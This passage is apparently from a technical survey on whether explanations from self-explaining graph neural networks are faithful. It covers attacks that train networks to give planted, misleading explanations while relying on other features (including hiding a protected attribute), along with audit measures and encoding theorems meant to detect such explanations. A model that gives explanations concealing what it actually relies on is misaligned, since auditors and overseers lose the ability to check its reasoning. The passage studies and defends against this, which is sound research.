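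The evidence is indirect, however, because the bias made it possible for the network to rely on the base but didn't force it to, and the agreement score doesn't show how much it did. Agreement with the motif would also fall if the explanation method broke down on the biased network and returned arbitrary edges. Swapping the base for another and checking whether the network's label changes would settle this. Adebayo and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their hospital tag.

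### Planting the explanation itself

Because the correct explanation is hard to establish, researchers can instead plant one they know is wrong. Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explaining graph networks to give explanations that could not account for their accuracy, such as a comma that appears in every review. The networks must therefore have relied on something else to make accurate predictions.

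Their attack adds a second loss to the ordinary one. For each class y they choose a target score for every node, p = 1 for the nodes they want in the explanation and p = 0 for the rest, and minimise

classification loss + average over nodes of BCE(score given by the extractor, p),

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is smallest when the scores equal the targets. They recommend switching off the network's usual penalties, which might conflict with the second term.

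They used four datasets. Two also appear in the proofs: the graphs of red and blue nodes (plus one green and one violet), and the film reviews with one comma and one full stop each. The others were handwritten digits turned into graphs of image patches, and molecules from the MUTAG collection. The target explanation was background patches for the digits and punctuation for the reviews. The table shows averages over five runs. F1 here measures how closely the explanations matched the planted ones, on the graphs the network classified correctly.

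| Data | Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, attack | F1, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | GSAT | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.7 |
| Red and blue | DIR | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.4 |
| Red and blue | SMGNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6 |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 93.8% | 93.6 |
| Digits | DIR | 41.8% | 94.7% | 96.3 |
| Digits | SMGNN | 89.9% | 95.3% | 94.9 |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 79.6% | 95.0 |
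| Molecules | DIR | 76.1% | 77.5% | 92.6 |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 79.2% | 78.2% | 94.9 |
| Reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 82.6% | 97.2 |
| Reviews | DIR | 84.3% | 82.3% | 95.8 |
| Reviews | SMGNN | 83.1% | 82.8% | 59.2 |

The attack worked in eleven of the twelve cases and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The exception was SMGNN on reviews, where the test set contains sentences unlike those in training. On validation data that resembled the training data, the F1 was 96.5.

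Accuracy rose under the attack in three cases. DIR gained 1.4 points on molecules and more than 50 on digits, and SMGNN gained 5.4 on digits. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that putting the label into the explanation can help a network learn. It might help because the target scores depend on the correct class, so the second loss trains the extractor directly as a classifier, whereas ordinary training trains it only through the predictor.

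They also reversed the attack and planted explanations that people would find convincing. The networks learned to return explanations close to those humans had marked as correct, while also relying on attributes that the explanations left out. So agreement with a human answer, including that of the two radiologists, does not show that an explanation is faithful. A company that controlled a model's training could exploit this to hide the model's use of a protected attribute.

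### Auditing the faithfulness measures

Faithfulness measures are supposed to catch such cases when the correct explanation is unknown, by changing the input and checking how the output responds. Researchers had mostly validated these measures by testing whether they give higher scores to explanations that match human annotations, or whether the scores fall as explanations are made more random. Neither test uses explanations known to be wrong, and the attack produces many of them.

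Azzolin and colleagues imagine an auditor who receives graphs with their explanations and must reject the unfaithful ones. The auditor has a set of permitted changes. If the measure tests sufficiency, the auditor makes up to 50 changes to each graph and rejects the explanation if any of them changes the network's label. The rejection ratio is the share of explanations rejected:

rejection ratio = (1/n) × number of graphs G for which f(G′) ≠ f(G) for at least one tested G′,

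where f is the whole network, extractor included, and n is the number of graphs. For measures of necessity the condition is reversed, so the auditor rejects an explanation if a change to it leaves the label the same.

Every planted explanation is wrong, so a good measure should have a ratio near 100 per cent. Each cell below gives the range over the three networks.

| Measure | What the auditor does | Red and blue | Digits | Molecules | Reviews |
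|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | deletes everything outside the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| RFid− | deletes random edges outside it | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Suf | replaces the rest with part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Fid+ | deletes the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| CF | perturbs both parts according to their scores | 5–50% | 91–95% | 55–69% | 23–42% |
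| EST | keeps the explanation and deletes any of the rest | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

RFid− and Fid− fail for different reasons. RFid− deletes only edges, but the label in the red and blue task depends on the number of nodes of each colour, so deleting edges should not affect it. Fid− makes a single drastic change by deleting everything outside the explanation. Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, and the network predicts 0, with the green node as its explanation. The deletion leaves no red or blue nodes. Blue is still not in the majority, so the prediction is still 0 and the explanation passes.

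Fid+ did worst on molecules, with a rejection ratio of 4 to 5 per cent. Deleting the planted explanation changed the label about 95 per cent of the time, which makes the explanation look necessary. But the predictor computes the label from the explanation, so changing the explanation can easily change the label, even if the explanation shows nothing about how the extractor arrived at the answer. Azzolin and colleagues therefore regard measures of necessity as unsuitable for finding codes. Adding a sufficiency test to Fid+ does not solve the problem, because a wrong explanation can pass both.

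### The extension sufficiency test

The last row of the table is their own measure, the extension sufficiency test (EST). For an explanation R of a graph G,

EST(R, G) = max d( f(G), f(G′) ) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

where d is a distance between outputs. It looks for the worst case among all the graphs one can make by keeping R and deleting some or all of the rest. In the example above, keeping the green node and one blue node puts blue in the majority, so the output changes and EST rejects the explanation.

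EST rejected only about 48 per cent of the explanations in the red and blue task because its definition covers every G′, but the auditor tries only 50. A graph with 80 other nodes has 2^80 of them. Suppose the auditor keeps each of the other nodes with probability one half. With five red nodes and three blue ones, blue has the majority in 37 of the 256 outcomes, so 50 tries will almost certainly find one. With 50 red nodes and 30 blue ones, the chance per try is about 1 per cent, and 50 tries succeed only about 38 per cent of the time. Deleting all the red nodes would give blue the majority in a single try, but a random search is very unlikely to do that.

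As Azzolin and colleagues allowed more tries, EST's rejection ratio climbed steadily to about 65 per cent, while those of the other measures levelled off around 17 per cent or did not rise at all. The other measures fall short because of what they are allowed to change, and more tries cannot fix this.

A high rejection ratio doesn't show that a measure is good, because a measure that rejected every explanation would score 100 per cent. Suf comes close to doing so on digits and molecules. When Azzolin and colleagues tested the measures on explanations that contained all the relevant information, Suf and CF wrongly rejected them, while EST accepted them. But EST can raise false alarms too. Deleting half a molecule may leave something unlike anything in the network's training data, and the label may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk, arguing that an auditor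 without the training data can't tell such a false alarm from a real failure, and that wrongly trusting an explanation is worse than wrongly rejecting one.

EST also cannot detect that an explanation is too long. If the explanation is the whole graph, the only G′ to test is G itself, so the distance is zero. An explanation that contains every feature the network uses plus twenty it ignores will also pass, despite making twenty spurious attributions.

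### Codes that nobody planted

Once they had EST, Azzolin and colleagues returned to normally trained networks. They tuned these to give short explanations, which for DIR meant forcing it to keep only 1 or 10 per cent of the nodes. The last column of the table describes the explanations they found when they inspected examples.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Typical explanation |
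|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet nodes |
| Red and blue | DIR (1%) | 98.0% | 70.2% | green and violet nodes |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | single atoms, weakly related to the class |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | single atoms, weakly related to the class |
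| Reviews | DIR (10%) | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation and common function words |
| Reviews | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |
| Reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole sentence |

So these codes can arise in ordinary training, though often they don't, and no design was safe or unsafe on every dataset. SMGNN highlighted the background of digits but sensible words in reviews, while GSAT highlighted the digit itself but uninformative atoms. GSAT's figure on reviews is 0.0 per cent because its explanation leaves nothing out, and EST has to pass such an explanation.

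The older measures gave inconsistent results here. For SMGNN on the red and blue task, Fid− rejected 54 per cent of explanations on average, with a standard deviation of 45 points between training runs. Someone who trained the network only once might have concluded that nearly all or almost none of its explanations were unfaithful.

The digits partly confirm this independently of EST, because we know which patches belong to the digit. Ranking patches by SMGNN's scores gave an AUROC of 43.2 per cent against the true digit, slightly worse than a random order, while ranking them by GSAT's scores gave 82.5 per cent. For molecules and reviews, the evidence that an explanation is poor comes from EST and from looking at examples.

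### Running a network on its own explanation

Another way to test a self-explaining network is to feed its explanation back in and check whether it gives the same explanation again, which it often does not. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study why in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. They measure self-inconsistency as the distance between the list of edge scores from the first pass, M1, and the list from the second, M2, using for example the average absolute difference.

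In a graph network, each node repeatedly combines its own representation with those of its neighbours, and the extractor scores an edge from the representations of its two ends. On the second pass, the first set of scores weakens many of the edges. This changes how much information reaches each node, which is the immediate cause of the shift in scores.

That explains why scores can change, but not why some stay the same. On a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains one of two known motifs, the motif's edges kept their scores, and most of the change was in a subset of the other edges. Tai and colleagues propose that a network learns a definite signal for some edges, marking them as important or unimportant regardless of what surrounds them, while the scores of the rest depend on context.

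To test this, they compared the change in each edge's score with the changes in its neighbours' scores. With a weak size penalty, the two were more closely related for unimportant edges than for important ones, consistent with the hypothesis. As the penalty grew, the relation strengthened for important edges too. At the highest setting, it was sometimes stronger for important edges than for unimportant ones, and the network's accuracy had fallen from about 95–97 per cent to 81 per cent. They interpret this to mean that under a severe penalty, even the edges the network needs cannot keep stable scores.

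They then use the instability to correct explanations. If m is an edge's first score and Δ the change on the second pass, the corrected score is

max(0, (1 − ηΔ) m),

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an important edge has m = 0.8 and Δ = 0.05, and an unimportant one has m = 0.9 and Δ = 0.4. With η = 1 their scores become 0.76 and 0.54, which puts them in the right order. In experiments with four kinds of network on four datasets, the correction improved the match with the annotated explanations in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points, for 4 to 6 per cent more computation.

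That takes little effort and is useful if the annotations describe what the network relies on. But in these experiments an edge is "important" if the annotators marked it, and the planted explanations that people found convincing show how far such judgements can differ from what the network uses. The results on Fid−, which tests the network itself, were mixed. For one type of network on molecules, the share of changed labels rose from 0.37 to 1.22 per cent after the correction, although Tai and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs may have caused the rise.

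Their method of choosing η also has a weak point. They retrain the network's final classifier for ten epochs on the corrected explanations and pick the value that gives the best validation accuracy. Jethani and colleagues object to ROAR, an earlier test by Hooker and colleagues, because it retrains a model on masked inputs in much the same way, and the retrained model can learn whatever code the masks contain. A value of η that preserved a code could therefore give high validation accuracy.

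Self-consistency cannot rule out a code. In the red and blue example, if we feed the green node back to the network, there are no blue nodes to form a majority, so the network returns the green node again. The explanation is perfectly self-consistent, but it doesn't show how the network counted.

### Judging explanations by how well they generalise

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a different measure in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that a high fidelity score shows that an explanation reproduces the model's predictions, not that it identifies the real causes. Real causes should still hold when the data change, so they train a new network using the explanation as a guide and test it on data from a different distribution. During training, the network is penalised for sensitivity to nodes that the explanation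 marks as irrelevant. The explanation's score is the percentage gain over a network trained without the guide. For instance, if balanced accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.77, the explanation scores 10 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with 11,200 models. Two of their datasets have planted motifs, triangles in one and pentagons in the other. They made the negative examples by removing one edge from each motif, so that positives and negatives otherwise look alike. They also used molecules and created the change in distribution by training on one quarter of the range of a property, such as molecular weight, and testing on the other quarters.

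This measure is useful, especially to a chemist who wants to find out which part of a molecule causes an effect, but it tests whether the explanation is right about the world rather than whether it is faithful to the model. If the biased network in the MixMotif test recognises bases, a faithful explanation will identify the base, and a new network guided by that explanation will do badly once bases and motifs no longer go together. An explanation that wrongly attributed the original network's predictions to the motif would score higher. The measure is therefore least reliable as a test of faithfulness for models that learned the wrong thing, which are the ones that most need checking.

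### From planted cases to ordinary models

None of these experiments measures how likely a network trained for practical use is to give spurious explanations. The attack produces wrong explanations because its loss rewards them, and even in the runs without an attack, Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that favour very short explanations. Tai and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which the usual way of tuning made the penalty too weak, so the explanations included many irrelevant edges. A network tuned for accuracy may therefore tend towards this fault rather than the one the attack plants.

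The networks are also small. Hide&Seek, for example, has about 3,000 parameters in total. A larger selector could support a more elaborate code, but it could just as easily make an honest selection easier to find.

Planted cases tend to be simple, so their detection rates may not carry over to real data. Suppose a network relies on a chemical group, and a molecule contains ten copies of it, any one of which is enough for the label. If the explanation is an irrelevant atom, EST can reject it only with a test graph that is missing all ten copies. If each copy is removed independently with probability one half, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024 per test graph, so 50 test graphs have about a 5 per cent chance of exposing the mistake. With a single copy, detection would be almost certain. Real data often contain this kind of repetition, and a test with one planted motif does not measure its effect.

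Even with a reliable detection rate, we would not know how likely a rejected explanation is to be spurious. Suppose EST rejects 95 per cent of spurious explanations, roughly its rate on the planted molecules, and also 20 per cent of good ones, because deleting atoms creates unfamiliar inputs. If one explanation in ten is spurious, then for every 1,000 explanations EST rejects 95 spurious ones and 180 good ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are false alarms. Only the 95 per cent comes from an experiment; the 20 per cent and the one in ten are assumed. Measuring them would require a collection of ordinary networks whose reasons are already known.

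## A derivation for graph networks, and what its relaxations change

Experiments cannot yet show how often explanations of ordinary networks are spurious, so a proof that some objective excludes them would be valuable. Zhao and colleagues offered one in 2023. Their loss adds to the usual one a term that rewards an explanation for producing internal embeddings like those of the full graph. They argued that this new loss matches, "with mild relaxations", an objective that prevents spurious explanations. Their algebra is correct, but the term that should prevent them cancels out of the exact objective and reappears only when the objective is relaxed.

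### The alignment loss

Let G be a graph, G′ its explanation and Y the label that the network predicts from G. The method looks for a G′ of limited size that minimises

cross-entropy between Y and the network's output on G′ + λ · L_align.

At each layer, the alignment loss L_align compares a node's embedding h in the full graph with its embedding h′ in the explanation, then adds up the differences over nodes and layers. Where a layer pools nodes together, it compares averages instead. Zhao and colleagues tried four ways of measuring the difference:

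- The direct version takes the squared distance between h and h′.
- The anchor version first clusters embeddings from the whole dataset into about 20 groups. It describes h and h′ by their distances to the group centres and compares the two lists.
- The Gaussian version turns those distances into probabilities of belonging to each group, which reduces the influence of remote centres. It then compares the probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
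- The mutual-information version trains a small network to score pairs of embeddings. The score should be high for a node paired with a copy of itself that has some neurons dropped, and low for two different nodes. The loss is small when h and h′ get a high score.

Their earlier paper on the method had only the direct and anchor versions, but it gave the same theoretical argument.

### From three-way information to a loss

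The argument starts from a diagram in which G, G′ and Y are overlapping circles, with areas that stand for entropy. The usual objective, I(G′;Y), is the overlap of G′ and Y. Part of that overlap lies inside G and part lies outside. Zhao and colleagues argue that an explanation in the outside part gives the right label without representing the graph, and that this is how spurious explanations arise. They therefore propose to maximise only the part that all three circles share:

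I(G;G′;Y) = E[ log ( p(G′,Y) p(G,G′) p(G,Y) / ( p(G,G′,Y) p(G) p(G′) p(Y) ) ) ].

*Multivariate information measures* (2011) describes two conventions for such a quantity, which have opposite signs for three variables. This formula follows the co-information convention, in which a positive value means that the variables share information.

Since p(G,G′,Y) = p(G′) p(G,Y|G′), the fraction inside the logarithm is a product of three ratios:

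p(G′,Y) / (p(G′) p(Y)) × p(G,G′) / (p(G) p(G′)) × p(G,Y) / p(G,Y|G′).

The average logarithm of the first ratio is I(G′;Y), and that of the second is I(G;G′). The third gives minus the information that G′ carries about the pair (G,Y), which equals H(G′|G,Y) − H(G′). Therefore

I(G;G′;Y) = I(G′;Y) + I(G;G′) + H(G′|G,Y) − H(G′).

Everything up to this point is exact. Zhao and colleagues then drop the two entropy terms, on the grounds that both are "closely related to perturbation budgets", meaning the limit on the explanation's size. This leaves the surrogate

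I(G′;Y) + I(G;G′).

The relaxations replace I(G′;Y) with the cross-entropy on the network's output, as GNNExplainer does. They first replace I(G;G′) with the information shared by the two embeddings, then replace that with one of the four measures of closeness.

### The new objective equals the old one

The following check is our own. Three-way information can also be written as

I(G;G′;Y) = I(G′;Y) − I(G′;Y|G).

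The last term is the part of the overlap that lies outside G. But a frozen network computes Y from G, so anyone who knows G already knows Y, and G′ cannot add anything. The term is zero, and

I(G;G′;Y) = I(G′;Y).

In the diagram, the circle for Y should lie entirely inside the circle for G. The region that Zhao and colleagues wanted to exclude is therefore empty, so their objective scores each explanation the same way as the objective it was meant to improve on.

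The term is still zero if the label is drawn at random from the network's output probabilities, as long as the method chooses G′ from G using randomness independent of that draw. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020) states the same equality for an input, its label and a learned encoding of the input, where the label and the encoding are independent given the input.

The two objectives differ if the method can use information about Y that is not in G. Suppose the label is a coin toss unrelated to the graph, and a method that knows the result returns one node for heads and another for tails. Then I(G′;Y) and I(G′;Y|G) are both 1 bit, so the three-way objective is correctly zero. The objectives cannot differ in this way when the label to explain is the network's own output on G.

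The same calculation shows that the entropy terms sum to −I(G;G′) − I(G′;Y|G), and the second part is zero. So the exact objective contains I(G;G′) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Dropping the entropy terms leaves only the positive copy, which becomes the alignment loss.

The function x1 OR NOT x2, which does not depend on x3, suggests that the derivation went wrong by replacing I(G′;Y) with the output of f on a masked input. When all eight inputs are equally likely, x3 shares no information with the output, so both exact objectives rank {x3} last. It ties for first only after the replacement. The new derivation keeps this replacement, which Huang and colleagues treat as a change of objective. Even the exact objectives do not exclude proxy features.

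### What the surrogate rewards

A size budget limits how many edges an explanation may have but does not fix its entropy, so the dropped terms are hard to ignore. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, point out that if a method always gives the same explanation for the same graph, I(G;G′) equals H(G′). The surrogate then rewards explanations for varying from graph to graph, whatever the source of the variation.

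Suppose every graph consists of a motif, a base with the same number of edges, and one green and one violet node. The two classes are equally common, and each has four equally common motifs. The base is one of 32 equally common shapes and is independent of the class. The network relies on the motif. The last column of the table gives the values of a graph information bottleneck, which subtracts I(G;G′) where the surrogate adds it. All values are in bits.

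| Explanation | I(G′;Y) | I(G;G′) | Three-way objective | Surrogate | I(G′;Y) − ½ I(G;G′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green or violet node, chosen by class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Motif | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Base | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |

The network ignores the base. The three-way objective ranks it last, but the surrogate ranks it first, so in this example the relaxation reintroduces a spurious explanation.

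A benefit of the surrogate is that it ranks the motif above a coloured node that merely signals the class. The three-way objective cannot separate the two, and the bottleneck scores the node higher. If I(G;G′) had a weight between 0 and ½ instead of 1, the motif would rank first overall. But the range of weights that works depends on how varied the irrelevant parts of the graph are. If the base carried 13 bits instead of 5, the weight would have to be below 0.1.

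Researchers have thus used the same term with opposite signs to keep irrelevant material out of explanations. Miao and colleagues' method, GSAT, penalises I(G;G′), as does Huang and colleagues' modified bottleneck. Miao and colleagues also prove a theorem for the case where each graph contains a pattern that determines its true label up to independent noise, and each pattern corresponds to exactly one noise-free label. In that case, the pattern maximises I(G′;Y) − β I(G;G′) for every β between 0 and 1.

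The table has four motifs per class, which breaks this theorem's one-to-one condition, so it does not contradict the theorem. With one motif per class, the motif and the coloured node would tie. The theorem guarantees that the true pattern reaches the maximum, but it does not rule out something else reaching it too.

The part about noise also appears to be wrong. The proof assumes that noise independent of the graph remains independent of it once the label is known, which is generally false. For example, if two patterns are equally common and the label disagrees with the pattern 10 per cent of the time, the pattern carries 0.53 bits about the label and 1 bit about the graph. At β = 0.8 the pattern scores −0.27, while an empty explanation scores 0.

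*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) also notes that the bottleneck alone does not guarantee a purely causal subgraph, and that isolating causal effects requires additional interventions.

### From shared information to close embeddings

The alignment loss does not compute I(G;G′), so it may behave better or worse than the surrogate. Here, Zhao and colleagues call it "safe" to assume that a graph's embedding represents the graph, and that later layers will process two graphs similarly if an earlier layer gives them nearby embeddings.

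Some of this reasoning holds. Processing cannot create information, so the information shared by the embeddings is a lower bound on I(G;G′). If the embeddings of G and G′ are identical for every graph, they share as much information as that network's embeddings allow. But sharing that much information does not require the embeddings to be close. An explanation whose embedding was always the exact negative of the original would share just as much information while being far away. Closeness is therefore a separate requirement, and the method has to be judged on it.

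Identical embeddings guarantee identical outputs if the rest of the computation depends only on the embeddings. In a graph network, this is true only after the last round of message passing. Before then, the computation also depends on the edges, some of which the explanation has removed. If a method masks only edges, for example, the node features entering the first layer are identical whichever edges it removes, but that layer's outputs can differ widely. Tai and colleagues attribute unstable explanations to this dependence on surrounding edges. Comparing embeddings at every layer, as Zhao and colleagues do, reduces the problem.

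Nearby embeddings give a weaker guarantee than identical ones. If the later layers can magnify a difference by a factor of 50, two embeddings 0.02 apart can produce outputs that differ by 1.

Even a perfect match does not show which input features produced the embedding. In a simple case, the embedding is f itself, with f(x) = x1 OR NOT x2. The original input (1,1,1) has embedding 1. Keeping only x3 gives the masked input (0,0,1), whose embedding is also 1. An explanation consisting only of x3 therefore has zero alignment loss and zero output error, even though f does not use x3.

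A single-number embedding is an extreme case, so the next table adds three networks that compute the same f through different hidden states. It shows the squared distance between the hidden states of the masked input and (1,1,1). In the last network, the hidden state also contains 2·x3, which the later layers do not use.

| Kept | Output | f itself | (x1, NOT x2) | x2 AND NOT x1 | (x1, NOT x2, 2·x3) |
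|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Alignment breaks the tie correctly for the network with hidden state (x1, NOT x2), because masking has switched on NOT x2, which shows in the hidden state but not in the output. The tie remains for the network that computes x2 AND NOT x1. For the last network, alignment favours {x3} at every positive λ, because removing x3 changes the hidden state more than removing x1 and x2 together does, even though removing x3 has no effect on the output.

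Zhao and colleagues introduced anchors partly because some dimensions of an embedding matter more than others, but in the last network anchors make the error worse. Its eight possible hidden states form two clusters, one for each value of x3, with centres (½, ½, 0) and (½, ½, 2). The original state is 2.12 from the first centre and 0.71 from the second. Keeping only x3 gives the same two distances, so the anchor loss and the Gaussian loss are both 0. Keeping only x1 swaps the distances and gives an anchor loss of 4. The clusters show which dimensions vary most across the data, but the network's output need not depend on them.

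A theorem about graph sparsification, which replaces a graph with one that has fewer edges, supports the same conclusion. *Spectral Graph Sparsification Preserves Representation Geometry in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that embeddings stay stable through several layers if the sparser graph approximates the original's spectrum, which roughly describes how signals spread through the graph. One way to choose the edges uses a quantity called effective resistance, which depends only on the graph's structure, not on the label or the network's weights. So edges can preserve the embeddings without being the ones that determined the output. However, an explanation of half a dozen edges is usually too small to approximate a whole graph in this way, so the theorem does not show that the alignment loss fails in practice.

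### What would make the claim valid

No weighting of the information terms can rescue the original argument, since the exact three-way objective adds nothing to I(G′;Y). A claim about embeddings could be true without it. Let R be the set of features that the network relied on for a given input. The smallest explanation with a perfectly matching embedding is exactly R if three conditions hold:

- Every masked input with the same embedding as the original also has the same values for the features in R.
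- Removing a feature in R always changes its value.
- Features outside R have no effect on the embedding.

If an explanation left out a feature in R, the masked input would have a different value for that feature, so its embedding could not match. Every matching explanation therefore contains all of R. An explanation containing only R also matches, because the other features do not affect the embedding.

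The condition on removal is easy to break. At the input (0,0,1), the example function returns 1 because x2 is 0. Replacing x2 with a baseline of 0 changes nothing, so even the empty explanation matches the hidden state (x1, NOT x2) exactly. A baseline outside the normal range would avoid this, but it would move the masked input further from the training data.

The other two conditions require an embedding that keeps every feature the network relied on and discards the rest. Early layers usually keep too much, while the final output keeps too little, as the table showed. Some layer in between might do better, but to check this we would need to know R, which the explanation is supposed to find. Even the layer (x1, NOT x2) meets the third condition only if R includes x2, a feature that worked against the output at (1,1,1).

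### Why alignment may still help

The alignment loss should still make both causes of spurious explanations that Zhao and colleagues identified less common, though it rules out neither. A label with two classes gives the search at most one bit to match. Their networks had three layers with 64 numbers per node in each, so a masked graph is much less likely to match them all by accident. The comparison also uses the embedding of a real graph, which discourages masked graphs that the network treats as unlike anything in its training data.

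The measured gains are consistent with this. The Gaussian version made explanations more stable and raised PGExplainer's agreement with the marked chemical groups in molecules, measured by AUROC, from 83.7 to 95.9 per cent.

Miao and colleagues tracked PGExplainer and another method, GraphMask, as they trained on the same kind of molecules. In the first five to ten passes through the data, both methods found good explanations while their losses were still high. Further training lowered the losses but made the explanations much worse. Miao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the methods pick up features that happen to separate the training labels. Adding a term that ties the explanation to the original graph's embedding could limit this decline, but they did not test one.

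The weight λ still has to be chosen carefully. When Zhao and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 1,000 with PGExplainer, agreement with the expected edges first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to too little weight on preserving the prediction. Another possible cause is that a large λ makes the search preserve everything in the embeddings, including information like 2·x3 that the network carries but never uses. Checking whether the edges added at high λ change the network's output would help distinguish these causes.

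## Theorems that rule out answers encoded in the selection

A predictor trained on the selector's own masks can learn to infer the label from which features they keep. If its output for a kept set S were always P(y | x_S), the probability of the label given only the values of the features in S, that output would not depend on how the selector chose S. Encoding the label in the choice of S would then not improve the explanation's score.

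### Masks that carry no information

EVAL-X, the evaluator from Jethani and colleagues, meets this condition. Its training maximises

E[ log q(y | m(x, r)) ],

where q is the predictor, r is a mask that keeps each feature on a coin toss, and m(x, r) puts a marker in place of each removed feature. At the optimum, q equals the true conditional distribution for every subset of features.

To prove this, we group the training examples by the set R that the mask keeps. With d features, each set has probability 2^−d. The coin tosses are independent of x and y, so among the examples in group R that share the values x_R, the labels follow P(y | x_R). The average log-probability for those examples is

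−H(P(y | x_R)) − KL( P(y | x_R) ‖ q(y | R, x_R) ),

where H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero only when q equals P(y | x_R). The marker lets q identify R, so q can match every group at once. Every group also has positive weight, so q must match all of them to reach the maximum.

The proof fails for masks from a trained selector, because they depend on x.

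REAL-X trains its predictor on coin-toss masks and trains a selector alongside it to maximise E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s| ], where s is the selector's own mask. The predictor never trains on the selector's masks. The selector samples hard (yes-or-no) masks, which have no derivative, so REAL-X estimates the gradient with REBAR. REBAR uses soft masks only to reduce noise in the estimate, so the objective still scores hard masks.

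For the function x1 OR NOT x2, one code kept the idle feature x3 when the output was 0 and nothing otherwise. Under the ideal q, both choices give output 1 a probability of 3/4. The code therefore predicts no better than keeping nothing, and costs λ/4 more per input. The best selections under the ideal q depend on λ, with natural logarithms throughout:

| Price per feature | Kept when the output is 1 | Kept when the output is 0 |
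|---|---|---|
| λ below 0.29 | one feature that settles the output | x1 and x2 |
| λ from 0.29 to 0.69 | nothing | x1 and x2 |
| λ above 0.69 | nothing | nothing |

In the middle row, the explanation is empty exactly when the output is 1, so anyone who knows the method can infer the output from the explanation chosen. The objective does not reward this encoding, since the empty explanation scores log(3/4). The encoding is a by-product of the size penalty, so it can still occur even though independent masks remove the reward for it.

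### Encoding as conditional dependence

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both kinds of code. An explanation tells the reader that the kept features have the values a, and also that the method chose to keep the set S. Let E_S be 1 when the method chooses S and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, with positive probability, it returns an explanation (S, a) for which y and E_S are dependent given x_S = a. This is equivalent to

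P(y | x_S = a, E_S = 1) ≠ P(y | x_S = a).

For the empty explanation in the middle row, output 1 has probability 3/4 on the right-hand side and probability 1 on the left-hand side.

Encoding requires that the kept values don't fully determine whether the method would choose S, and that the choice adds information about the label beyond those values. A method that always keeps the same features doesn't encode, because its choice is fixed in advance. A method that switches between x1 and x2 according to pure noise doesn't encode either, because its choice adds no information about the label.

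The definition also covers a subtler case from Puli and colleagues. A review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The method uses the whole review to determine that the film was bad, then shows only "terrible", because that word suggests a bad review more strongly than "not great" does. Although "terrible" describes the reviewer's day, selecting it still reveals that the reviewer disliked the film.

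If a method does not encode, predicting from its explanation is the same as predicting from the values shown. Puli and colleagues call this "what you see is what you get", and say that such an explanation contains all the informative inputs used to produce it. That is true only if "informative" is meant narrowly. Suppose y is 1 when exactly one of two fair bits, x1 and x2, is 1, and the method keeps x3 when x1 = 1 and x4 otherwise, where x3 and x4 are noise. Since x1 alone does not help predict y, the method does not encode. Yet its choice always depends on x1, which helps determine the label and never appears in the explanation. These explanations also don't help predict y, so a method needs to be predictive as well as non-encoding.

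### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues say that a score detects encoding weakly if no encoding method can reach the maximum score, and strongly if every non-encoding method scores above every encoding one. They compare scores on an example with three fair bits, a, b and c. The label equals a 90 per cent of the time when c = 1, and equals b 90 per cent of the time when c = 0. The encoding method shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never shows c. When it shows a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9, although the probability given a = 1 alone is only 0.7.

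As Puli and colleagues formulate them, two existing scores, ROAR and FRESH, measure how well the features outside the explanation predict the label, and are highest when those features do not predict it at all. When c = 1, the encoding method leaves out b and c, but b does not affect the label in that case, and c alone never predicts it. The same holds with a and b exchanged when c = 0. The encoding method therefore gets the maximum score, so neither score detects encoding even weakly.

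EVAL-X does detect encoding weakly. Its score is the average of log P(y | x_S), which falls short of the maximum by the average of KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_S) ). At the maximum this gap is zero, so whenever the method selects S, the selected values give the same label probabilities as the full input. Averaging over the inputs with x_S = a for which the method selects S gives P(y | x_S = a, E_S = 1) = P(y | x_S = a), so the method does not encode.

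That proof covers only the maximum without a limit on size. Methods that keep explanations short usually stay below it, and there EVAL-X can rank an encoding method above a non-encoding one. To fix this, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (average of I(E_S; y | x_S = a)).

The mutual information in the penalty is zero exactly when the method does not encode. The table applies both scores to the three-bit example.

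| What the method keeps | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| whichever of a and b it points to | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

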